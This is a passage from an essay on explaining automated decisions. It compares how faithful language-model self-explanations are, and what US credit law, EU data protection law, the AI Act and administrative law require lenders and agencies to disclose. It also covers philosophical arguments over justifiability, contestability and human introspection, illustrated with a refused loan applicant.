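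Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether an explanation helps people make decisions and act on them. They still want explanations to be faithful, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again needs to know what actually determined the decision, so tests of faithfulness are still necessary and need improving.

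### Predicting an answer and describing how the model reached it

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some concern whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, and others concern whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer. Suppose a model writes that Messi is a footballer and that free throws belong to basketball, then rejects the sentence "Messi shot a free throw." A reader could correctly predict that it will accept "Messi took a corner kick." The prediction would be just as good if the model's activations had determined the answer before it wrote the first word, because the model's answers can follow the rule in its explanation whether or not it used the written steps to apply that rule.

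An explanation can also help someone predict an answer while giving the wrong cause. The two employees differed in both education and time with the company. Predictors read that short service was the main risk, saw that the second employee had served longer, and correctly guessed that GPT-5.2 would change its answer. But the extra education may have caused the change, and the explanation would have scored just as well. Mayne and colleagues let two features change at once because they wanted realistic cases in which features interact, so a correct guess doesn't always show which feature mattered. Finding out would require running the model again with each change on its own.

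The accuracy of a model's stated reasons probably also depends on what influenced the answer. In the medical and employment records, the features that moved the models' answers were often ones that anybody would cite, such as chest pain or salary. A model that gives conventional reasons will then often be right about its own answers, and an outsider who gives conventional reasons will do nearly as well. Nobody would offer a planted tag or a pedestrian's gender as a reason for an answer, and the explanations largely omit such influences. This would explain both the positive average and the failures, though the datasets differ in other ways and nobody has tested it directly.

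If it is right, self-explanations are least reliable where a refused applicant most needs them. A language model would very likely mention her missed payment and her debt, because they are conventional reasons. It might leave out a driver such as her postcode, and she can't work out whether it did from a high average gain over thousands of other people's cases.

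## What the law asks decision makers to disclose

Whether the bank may legally leave the postcode out of its letter to A depends on what kind of account of the decision the law requires. US credit law requires a lender to report the factors that led to its decision. European data protection law also requires the report to be understandable to the person. Courts that review US government agencies look mainly at whether the grounds an agency gave when it acted justify the action.

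### The notice a refused borrower receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. Congress amended it in 1976, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history. Legislators thought rejected applicants would benefit from learning specific reasons, such as having lived in the area too briefly or having recently changed jobs, rather than just that they didn't meet the lender's standards.

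Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, turns the Act into detailed rules. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant that it has refused her. The lender must either give her specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

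The bureau's official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, which rules out unsound letters, such as one that cites A's time in her job. The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, which rules out letters that are incomplete in an important way. Listing the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, which a different statute requires, doesn't satisfy either requirement, because the lender's own decision may have depended on other factors.

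Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must disclose the real reason even when the applicant may not see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan, and the commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender therefore has to provide a short list of the factors behind the decision, but doesn't have to justify using them.

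### Which factors are the principal ones

The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help. It allows two methods of choosing them, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score.

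When A is compared with all applicants, using the population averages from earlier, the flag adds 1.2 points to her logit, her missed payment adds 0.4 and her debt adds 0.3. The other method compares her with people the bank only just approves. Their logits are about 0 and hers is 1.3, so the three factors must together account for a difference of about 1.3. If a quarter of those people live in marked postcodes, the flag accounts for 1.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.125 of that difference, which leaves less than 0.2 for the debt and the missed payment together.

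A's postcode ranks first under either method, so the bank's letter to her breaches the regulation, although the identical letter to B complies. Adding "and your postcode" would have made A's letter compliant, but she still wouldn't have learned that the flag alone made the difference.

The accepted methods also restrict which comparisons the lender can use. Comparing A with her neighbour reduced the flag's share to zero, but a single neighbour is not a substitute for either average. The restriction is weaker for a neural network, whose score is not a sum of separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method. The commentary doesn't specify which one to use when methods disagree.

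Disclosing only the formula would almost certainly not satisfy the law, because a formula lists every factor without showing which ones were the principal reasons for refusing a particular applicant.

### The nearest box on the form

CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters. The first has a checklist of 23 reasons and a space for others. Two of the reasons, "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", fit A's debt and missed payment quite well. Three more concern how long she has lived at her residence, whether it is temporary, and whether the lender could verify it, but none concerns where it is. A clerk using this list could easily produce the misleading letter unintentionally.

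Under Appendix C, if the reasons listed on the form aren't the ones the lender used, ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule. The lender has to change the form or write in the real reason. For instance, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The commentary also covers decisions by people. When a loan officer uses her own judgement, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that she actually reviewed. When a lender uses both a score and an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages.

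An officer who refuses a man because she dislikes his accent may well have reviewed his debts, so citing them would fit the wording about reviewed factors. Citing them would still breach the regulation, because they were not the principal reason. This breach would be much harder to prove than one involving a formula, which can be rerun.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how the adverse action notice rules of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) apply to complex algorithms. The law firm Ballard Spahr summarized the first in *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022). The duty to give reasons covers every credit decision, whatever technology the lender uses, and a lender can't defend itself by claiming that its model is too opaque to understand.

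CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives an example that closely fits the difference between a driver and a rationale. A model refuses an applicant because of her profession, and the lender writes that her projected income is insufficient. The bureau thought this would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it implied something about future income. The lender would have given a rationale for counting her profession against her instead of disclosing that her profession drove the decision.

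Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The bureau described the withdrawal as not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the bureau didn't question any document's content or conclusions.

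The withdrawal changed the lender's legal duties very little. The 2023 circular was a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements of its own. It relied on the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which still apply and make no exception for complex models. Lenders and enforcers have lost the bureau's statement of how it would apply these rules to such models, including the useful example about the profession.

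The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* lists the subjects as disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, and doesn't mention the notices. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect. The bureau now holds that the Act creates no such liability.

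The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and advocacy groups have challenged them in court. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that even if the challengers win, the Act would protect lenders who had relied on the amended rule in good faith. The bank might therefore have a stronger defence than before for using A's postcode but still have to tell her that it counted against her, because the duty to report a factor that drove a decision doesn't depend on whether the factor was a good ground for it.

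States can add their own disclosure duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. A would see the flag in her data and could object if the bank had marked her address by mistake, but even a complete list of inputs wouldn't show her which ones affected the decision.

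### The EU judgment on formulas

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Courts have disagreed about what this means. Górski reports that the Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required decision makers to disclose only the general weights, which apply to everybody. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought people should get both these weights and the reasons for their own result.

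The Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. When the customer asked how the agency had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy.

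The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation meets the standard. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

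The bank therefore couldn't satisfy A by sending her its formula, even though the formula describes the score exactly. The letter about her debt and missed payment wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't mention that the bank used her address against her. The sentence "With your missed payment and debt, we would have approved you at an unmarked address" would come close to what the Court described. The judgment thus covers both of Dhurandhar's stages. It doesn't require the principles to be good, but other parts of the GDPR give people a right to contest some automated decisions and have a human review them.

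These rights mostly concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Górski notes that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated an agency's score as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, applies more broadly. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision.

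Górski favors a broad reading of this right. He thinks the bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. He argues that formulas and numerical weights are useless to the consumer, and that a court that relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided. He is surely right about the formulas. But the directive's words "logic" and "effects on the decision" refer to what the processing did, so a legal justification could supplement a report of what drove the decision but couldn't replace it. An argument that left out the postcode wouldn't satisfy the directive, however well it cited the law.

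### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by high-risk systems. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system to make the decision must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A formula alone would meet neither requirement, because it doesn't show how the decision maker used the score or which elements mattered in this case.

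The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right there. It matters more for uses such as hiring, which have no equivalent directive.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that date is now less certain. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date arguably still holds. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and people may be unable to use it until the rules defining those systems apply.

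The phrase "main elements of the decision" also allows a partial account. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate after seeing a low score from a hiring model. She could accurately describe the role the score played and add her own reasons without mentioning what produced the score. Because the decision is hers, those reasons might count as its main elements. But if she simply followed the score, the main elements would be whatever produced it.

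### Government agencies and their stated grounds

Administrative law would require a public lender, but not a private bank, to defend its refusals. The leading US case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). A utility company's managers bought preferred shares during its reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert these into shares of the new company, as other shareholders could, and based its refusal on earlier court decisions about the duties of managers. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal.

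The SEC then defended its order in court on a different ground, its own experience with reorganizations. The Court refused to consider this new ground because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The SEC reconsidered the case, made essentially the same order for reasons drawn from its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

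The Chenery rule therefore excludes post hoc rationales supplied by lawyers, but it doesn't test whether the grounds in the record led the officials to their decision. An official could decide for a private reason, have her staff write a memorandum giving other grounds, and sign the memorandum and the formal decision on the same day. Like a chain of thought written to fit an answer, the memorandum would come before the formal decision without having caused it. Courts seldom investigate whether such a document gives the real reasons. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached his decision, and compared him to a judge.

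*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Justice Department made the request only after they approached it.

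The Court accepted that, given the evidence before him, Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, but it sent the decision back because the only reason he had given "seems to have been contrived". Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale.

This requirement is still much weaker than Regulation B's. The Court repeated that an agency's stated reason doesn't fail just because officials also had unstated ones, so courts can accept an incomplete rationale even though they reject an invented one. Judges normally need strong evidence of bad faith before they look beyond the agency's own record.

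If a public lender used the bank's formula, its letter to A could be legally inadequate for a different reason. The letter cites her missed payment and debt, but the lender approves loans for people with the same missed payment and debt at unmarked addresses, so those reasons don't explain why it treated her differently. Its lawyers couldn't supply the missing explanation by citing the postcode in court.

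### Judges and their reasons

The *Chenery* opinion contrasts review of an agency's decision with appeals from a judge. If a lower court reached the correct result, an appeal court must uphold it even if the judge relied on a wrong ground. Sending the case back would waste time, because the appeal court can decide a question of law for itself. But it can't make policy choices that Congress gave to an agency.

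A judge's stated reasons matter more when the law leaves her a choice, as in much of sentencing. An appeal court then reads them to check that she considered the proper factors and ignored improper ones, but it doesn't normally investigate what motivated her. The law guards against hidden motives mainly by disqualifying judges in advance, for instance when they have a financial interest in the case. Nobody has to prove that the interest would have changed the ruling.

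A judge's own reasons can make up for an unexplained score. Eric Loomis's sentencing in Wisconsin involved COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose owner kept its workings secret. Górski writes that the courts accepted this because the decision had a separate rationale. The rule on appeals doesn't settle whether people should accept the same from a machine, which is a moral question.

### One letter under each rule

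C's refusal is the best test of a well-argued but unfaithful rationale. The bank would have refused her at any address, and a letter that cites only her missed payment and debt gives adequate grounds by the bank's own standard, but it leaves out the flag. The table shows whether that letter would satisfy each rule if the rule applied to a decision like hers.

| Rule | What the decision maker must give | Letter citing only the missed payment and debt |
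|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors actually scored | Breach: measured against all applicants, the flag cost her three times as much as the missed payment |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | An intelligible account of how the system actually used her data | Breach: it hides the use of her address |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably a breach if the score settled the matter; unclear if a person did |
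| *Chenery* | Adequate grounds, stated when the agency acted | Satisfied |
| *Department of Commerce* | A stated reason that is not contrived | Satisfied, because the debt did count |
| Appeal from a judge | A correct result or, where the judge had a choice, proper stated reasons | Satisfied |

If the stated factor had played no part in the decision, as with the officer who cited debts but disliked an accent, only the *Department of Commerce* row would be likely to change. Even then, the challenger would need a record that showed the pretext. Emails from Ross's staff provided that evidence, but a court would have none if an official kept her real reason to herself.

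## Whether a good justification is enough

A letter that cites C's missed payment and debt as the reasons for refusing her leaves out her postcode, but it gives adequate grounds by the bank's own standard. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that adequate grounds matter more to the people affected than an account of what happened inside the model. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

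### The argument for justifiability

Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. People affected by a decision need normative reasons, which count in favour of it.
2. Post hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons, which moved the decision maker, but fail to deliver them.
3. People can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the model reached it.
4. A reliable model whose decisions people can justify therefore deserves trust without an explanation.

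Their main example is a program that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. It ranks a man called Tom low, and he demands to know why. LIME would give him the weights of a linear approximation built after the ranking, which wouldn't tell him whether the ranking was right. To judge that, Tom has to know how badly he needs a kidney compared with the others, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he could expect from it. He may also want an assurance that the hospital ignored race and religion.

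Babic and colleagues then make the case extreme. In a queue of 100 patients, the first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health, and the other 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, and they base that judgment on the ranking alone. Explaining how the program works wouldn't make the ranking any fairer.

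They use an example from medicine to show the link between reliability and trust. Researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because they trust the trials and the agencies that approve drugs. Alex John London had made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London prefers careful tests of a system's accuracy at a specific task to an explanation of how it works.

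Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also shifts attention from the decision maker to the decision. He points out that we require people to be able to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation. But his conclusion for lenders is much stricter. He argues that refusing a loan calls for an explanation, so a lender shouldn't use opaque machine learning to do it.

Robbins adds that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that once those are known, programmers can write the rules by hand. Babic and colleagues answer that a law school could agree to consider only college grades and admission-test scores and still need a model to learn how much weight to give each. This is a good answer, and it would also work for the bank, which could agree to consider only missed payments and debt. It helps less with photographs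 or free text, where nobody can list the acceptable inputs in advance.

Górski defends justifiable AI from the perspective of consumer law. He writes that nobody expects a judge to hand over a record of her neurons firing, and that people who tried tools like LIME in his research were unsure what to make of the results. He would still use technical tools to find out how the system works, and would have a person at the bank present the findings in a form the applicant can act on.

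### Reviewing a judge and reviewing a model

Babic and colleagues compare justifying an automated decision with hearing an appeal. A US appeal court normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. It reviews the reasons the trial judge gave, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same ruling and even the judge may not know what led her to it. It doesn't ask whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor is too friendly to the police.

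But the trial judge gave those reasons herself, as part of deciding the case. The program that ranked Tom produced none, so the hospital's staff would have to write them afterwards. That would put them in the position of the government lawyers in *Chenery*, whose new arguments the Supreme Court refused to consider. The analogy would work better for a hospital that first published its grounds for ranking patients and then checked the program's ranking against them.

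They also make an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, which would matter however good her written opinion was. So the cause of a decision is relevant, and courts ignore it mostly when nobody can prove what it was. In A's case, an analyst could prove the cause in a few minutes.

Their objection to post hoc tools has the same weakness. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel, describes Babic's example of a judge who refuses a prisoner parole. The court clerk says the reason is that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt, which fits the decision but hardly explains it. Babic thinks LIME works like the clerk, finding something after the decision that fits the output.

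The clerk's story is worthless because nobody can test it. The court can't repeat the hearing with the prisoner in a blue shirt. But the analyst can check a LIME score by rerunning the model, as she did with A's flag, so an explanation found after the decision can still be true.

Testing has limits too. At the same panel, Finale Doshi-Velez warned that any view of a large model covers only a small part of it. Someone who sees only flat patches of ground may not realize that together they form a mountain. This makes it hard to guarantee what process a model followed, especially if its owner has something to hide. A few reruns can establish that the flag decided A's case, but they can't rule out that something worse decided another applicant's.

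### Justifying a decision without knowing its cause

Tom's own case shows why it is difficult to justify a decision without knowing how the model reached it. Babic and colleagues consider one defence of the ranking, which is that coin flips decided the order. They think a lottery would ordinarily be a morally wrong way to allocate organs, although it might be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency. Whatever its merits, this defence works only if coin flips really did decide the order. A random order would put all 50 white patients ahead of all 50 Black patients with probability

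$$\frac{50!\;50!}{100!} \approx 10^{-29},$$

so nobody should accept the defence without checking the program.

They also suggest that a hospital might refuse to let race affect its decisions, whatever the consequences. To know whether it has kept this commitment, someone has to find out whether race affected the ranking. She can do this without looking inside the model, by changing the race in a patient's file and running the model again, but she is still looking for what drove the ranking. A claim that the decision was impartial depends on what the model did, unlike some normative reasons, such as how much a patient needs a kidney.

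Their reply to worries about hidden discrimination is to examine the distribution of outcomes. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule is still justified if the white patients were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's tests missed sickness in Black patients. Examining outcomes is a sensible way to audit a rule, but the hospital still has to find out what caused the gap before it can judge whether the rule is justified.

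A discriminatory driver can also leave no gap in refusal rates. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from marked postcodes and 1,000 from elsewhere, and refuses 300 in each group. The applicants from marked postcodes have lower debts, and without the flag the bank would have refused only 200 of them, so it refused 100 people because of the flag.

A finer comparison would expose A's refusal, because the bank lends to people at unmarked addresses who have the same missed payment and debt. It would find no difference for C, because the bank also refuses people like her at those addresses. C's refusal therefore has both a sound justification and a cause that may be discriminatory, and only examining her score would reveal that cause.

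Another of their examples counts against their view. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. They conclude, correctly, that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, because patients who understood the program would trust it less. But these patients would have good reason to trust it less, and they could hardly have discovered the rule from the outcomes. If ten patients drive such cars and each would otherwise have an even chance of a kidney, the rule means they receive half a kidney fewer in total, on average, which no hospital would notice in its statistics.

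A justification is also little help in predicting the next decision. Suppose the hospital tells Tom that sicker patients come first, and then his health gets worse. If the program actually ranks people by age, he won't move up the list. Babic and colleagues think that decision makers who change their rule, for example by treating the sickest patients for a while and then the poorest, should announce the change and defend it. But a hospital that relies on an unexplained program doesn't know which rule it has been following, so it can't announce a change of rule.

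Medicines are different in this respect. Every paracetamol tablet contains the same compound, and that compound can't respond to the patient's address. Patients and their doctors also want the same thing from the drug, whereas a bank and an applicant it refuses have opposing interests.

### When a good argument is easy to produce

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications. A bank would give the model the facts of the case and the output of its explanation tools. He acknowledges that the models sometimes invent facts, and hopes to restrain them with a layer of logical rules written by experts. Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justification at all. In their view, a machine can find out what most people believe is right, but most people can be wrong, as many were about slavery.

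There is also a more practical difficulty. A capable model could write that A should get the loan because she has missed only one payment and her debts are moderate, or that she shouldn't because she has already missed a payment and owes 40 per cent of her income. If a bank can get a good letter for any decision, receiving one tells the applicant almost nothing. Suppose 80 per cent of refusals are sound. The model writes a convincing letter for 95 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. For an applicant holding a convincing letter, the probability that her refusal was sound is

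$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90} = 0.81,$$

compared with 0.80 before she opened it. The numbers are invented, but the result hardly depends on them as long as the two success rates are close.

Having a person write the letter doesn't remove this problem, since lawyers argue for whichever side hires them. Babic and colleagues recognize that decision makers can produce false justifications. Their best reply is that a justification commits its author to something that others can examine. If the bank must state a general rule, such as "we refuse people with one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.4", a regulator can search for people it approved on the same terms. Such a search would discredit A's letter, though A couldn't do the search herself.

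They offer other reasons for requiring justifications. Having to write one may make people stop and think, and giving one shows respect for a patient who is refused care. They also mention, disapprovingly, that a justification can be used just to placate the person who receives it. An applicant who sees only the letter can't easily tell which purpose it serves.

### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

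*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates three purposes an account of a model can serve. Justification here means defending the use of the model as a whole, which is a job for experts. Recourse tells a person what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability gives her information she can use to demand that someone revoke a past decision. This information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

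Even if the bank had an excellent justification in this sense, A couldn't object to the use of her postcode, because nobody has told her about it. She only needs to be told that the bank would have approved her at an unmarked address. The bank won't volunteer this, because contesting a decision is adversarial, as the paper describes it, while recourse assumes that both sides cooperate.

Many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, and a decision maker can choose which ones to reveal. In the paper's example, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer might report only the first counterfactual, on the grounds that it is the smaller change. The paper argues that Kenji may rely on either, because nobody has an objective measure of which change is smaller and the employer is not allowed to use race.

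Checking every forbidden factor can take many queries, because some factors may matter only in combination. A woman refused an interview might find that changing only her race to white or only her sex to male wouldn't have helped, but that changing both would have. With *n* forbidden features that each have one alternative value, there are 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

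Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Employers rejected Kyle Behm for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To object, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder had affected the result but didn't affect his work, which he could do with reports from earlier jobs.

Another example shows that a person can have good grounds to contest a decision by a model that is accurate and uses only acceptable factors. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good reason to think he is in the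 other 5 per cent. He can contest the prediction only if he knows it was based on his diet and knows enough medicine to see the mistake.

According to the paper, a single automatically chosen counterfactual is unlikely to be enough. The paper proposes letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who understands both the model and the law. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Some cases have a simpler remedy. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for their debts, showing them the file will reveal the error more reliably than any counterfactual.

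### The case for a right to explanation

Cynthia Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations are unreliable, but concludes that decision makers shouldn't use models that need them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model on every input would amount to the model itself, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. If explanations disagree with the model in a tenth of cases, nobody who receives one can be sure that their case isn't among them. She recommends building models that people can follow instead.

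Babic and colleagues also favour such models where they work, but doubt that they can handle images, text or large medical records. So the two sides disagree less about lending than their titles suggest, because lending data are often a table of familiar features.

Rudin also worries about mistakes that nobody can trace. In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a very good prison record but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he found an error in one of the answers someone had filled in about him. The company that owned COMPAS kept its scoring method secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had affected his score. A study showing that COMPAS was accurate on average wouldn't have helped him.

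In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues for this right on moral grounds. A right limits what decision makers may do, and it is justified only if an important and widespread interest is under threat, the limit protects that interest better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, which covers a person's ability to put her interests to decision makers, to plan her life around their rules, and to hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness.

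Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, so he can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided arrest by obeying rules he didn't know. In a real case, Washington, D.C., introduced a scoring model for teachers in 2009 and used it to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

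Vredenburgh's question has a normative part and a causal part. Babic and colleagues would separate them, but she keeps them together because people need different things from each. A normative explanation gives the reasons in favour of a rule, which lets people argue that the rule is bad. A causal explanation lets them plan around the rule and notice when someone has applied it wrongly. The right to these explanations applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use algorithms.

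Her proposal would not automatically give A the table of changes. Free experts would provide the causal explanations, which would describe the effects of rules across the population. A would learn that an address in a marked postcode raises applicants' scores, but she would probably need one of the experts to work out that this had decided her case. She would still learn far more than she did from the bank's letter.

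Other philosophers reject the right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would rather assess a model's effects on society. The paper on contestability summarizes one of their objections as being that the right demands more openness than businesses, governments or even scientists now provide. The paper replies that these alternatives to the right leave no role for the person affected. One drawback of explanations, though, is that people who know how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, which will probably be easiest for those who are already well off.

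### How well people know their own reasons

Defenders of justifiability often reply that people can't explain their own decisions either. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent). Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

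In another experiment, women read a file about a job applicant and judged her character. The researchers varied several facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women's reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who hadn't read the file. The reports matched the real effects only for judgements of her intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements mostly from shared ideas about what usually influences people. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that an outsider's explanation was nearly as useful for predicting a language model's behaviour as the model's own explanation.

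Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of the materials, so participants couldn't have known how they would have reacted to another. The stocking experiment also showed only an average effect. Six of the 52 people chose the pair on the far left, and they were presumably right to deny that a preference for the right had influenced them. Planted-cue tests on language models avoid this problem by comparing the same model's answers with and without the cue.

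Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected which pair seemed best, and shoppers who said they had judged by quality would have been telling the truth. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite accurately while working on a problem, but make errors when they have to reconstruct them later.

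Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested reconstruction more directly in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice they handed over the photograph, and in some trials they asked the person to explain the choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the total to no more than 26 per cent.

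Those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made. Their reasons were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and his colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

People may have known why they chose a face and then forgotten, so the result doesn't show that they had no idea when they chose it. Few people also have strong reasons for preferring one stranger's photograph to another. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the task, but first had an interviewer guide some people through a careful recollection of their choice. These people detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent for the others. But the effect isn't confined to trivial choices. When Hall and others secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about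 moral questions in 2012, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the altered answers as their own.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues use facts like these in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) to argue that many demands on algorithms apply a double standard. Zerilli uses his comparison with the council that bans tall buildings to make the same point, that if sensible reasons in ordinary terms are enough from people, they should generally be enough from an algorithm.

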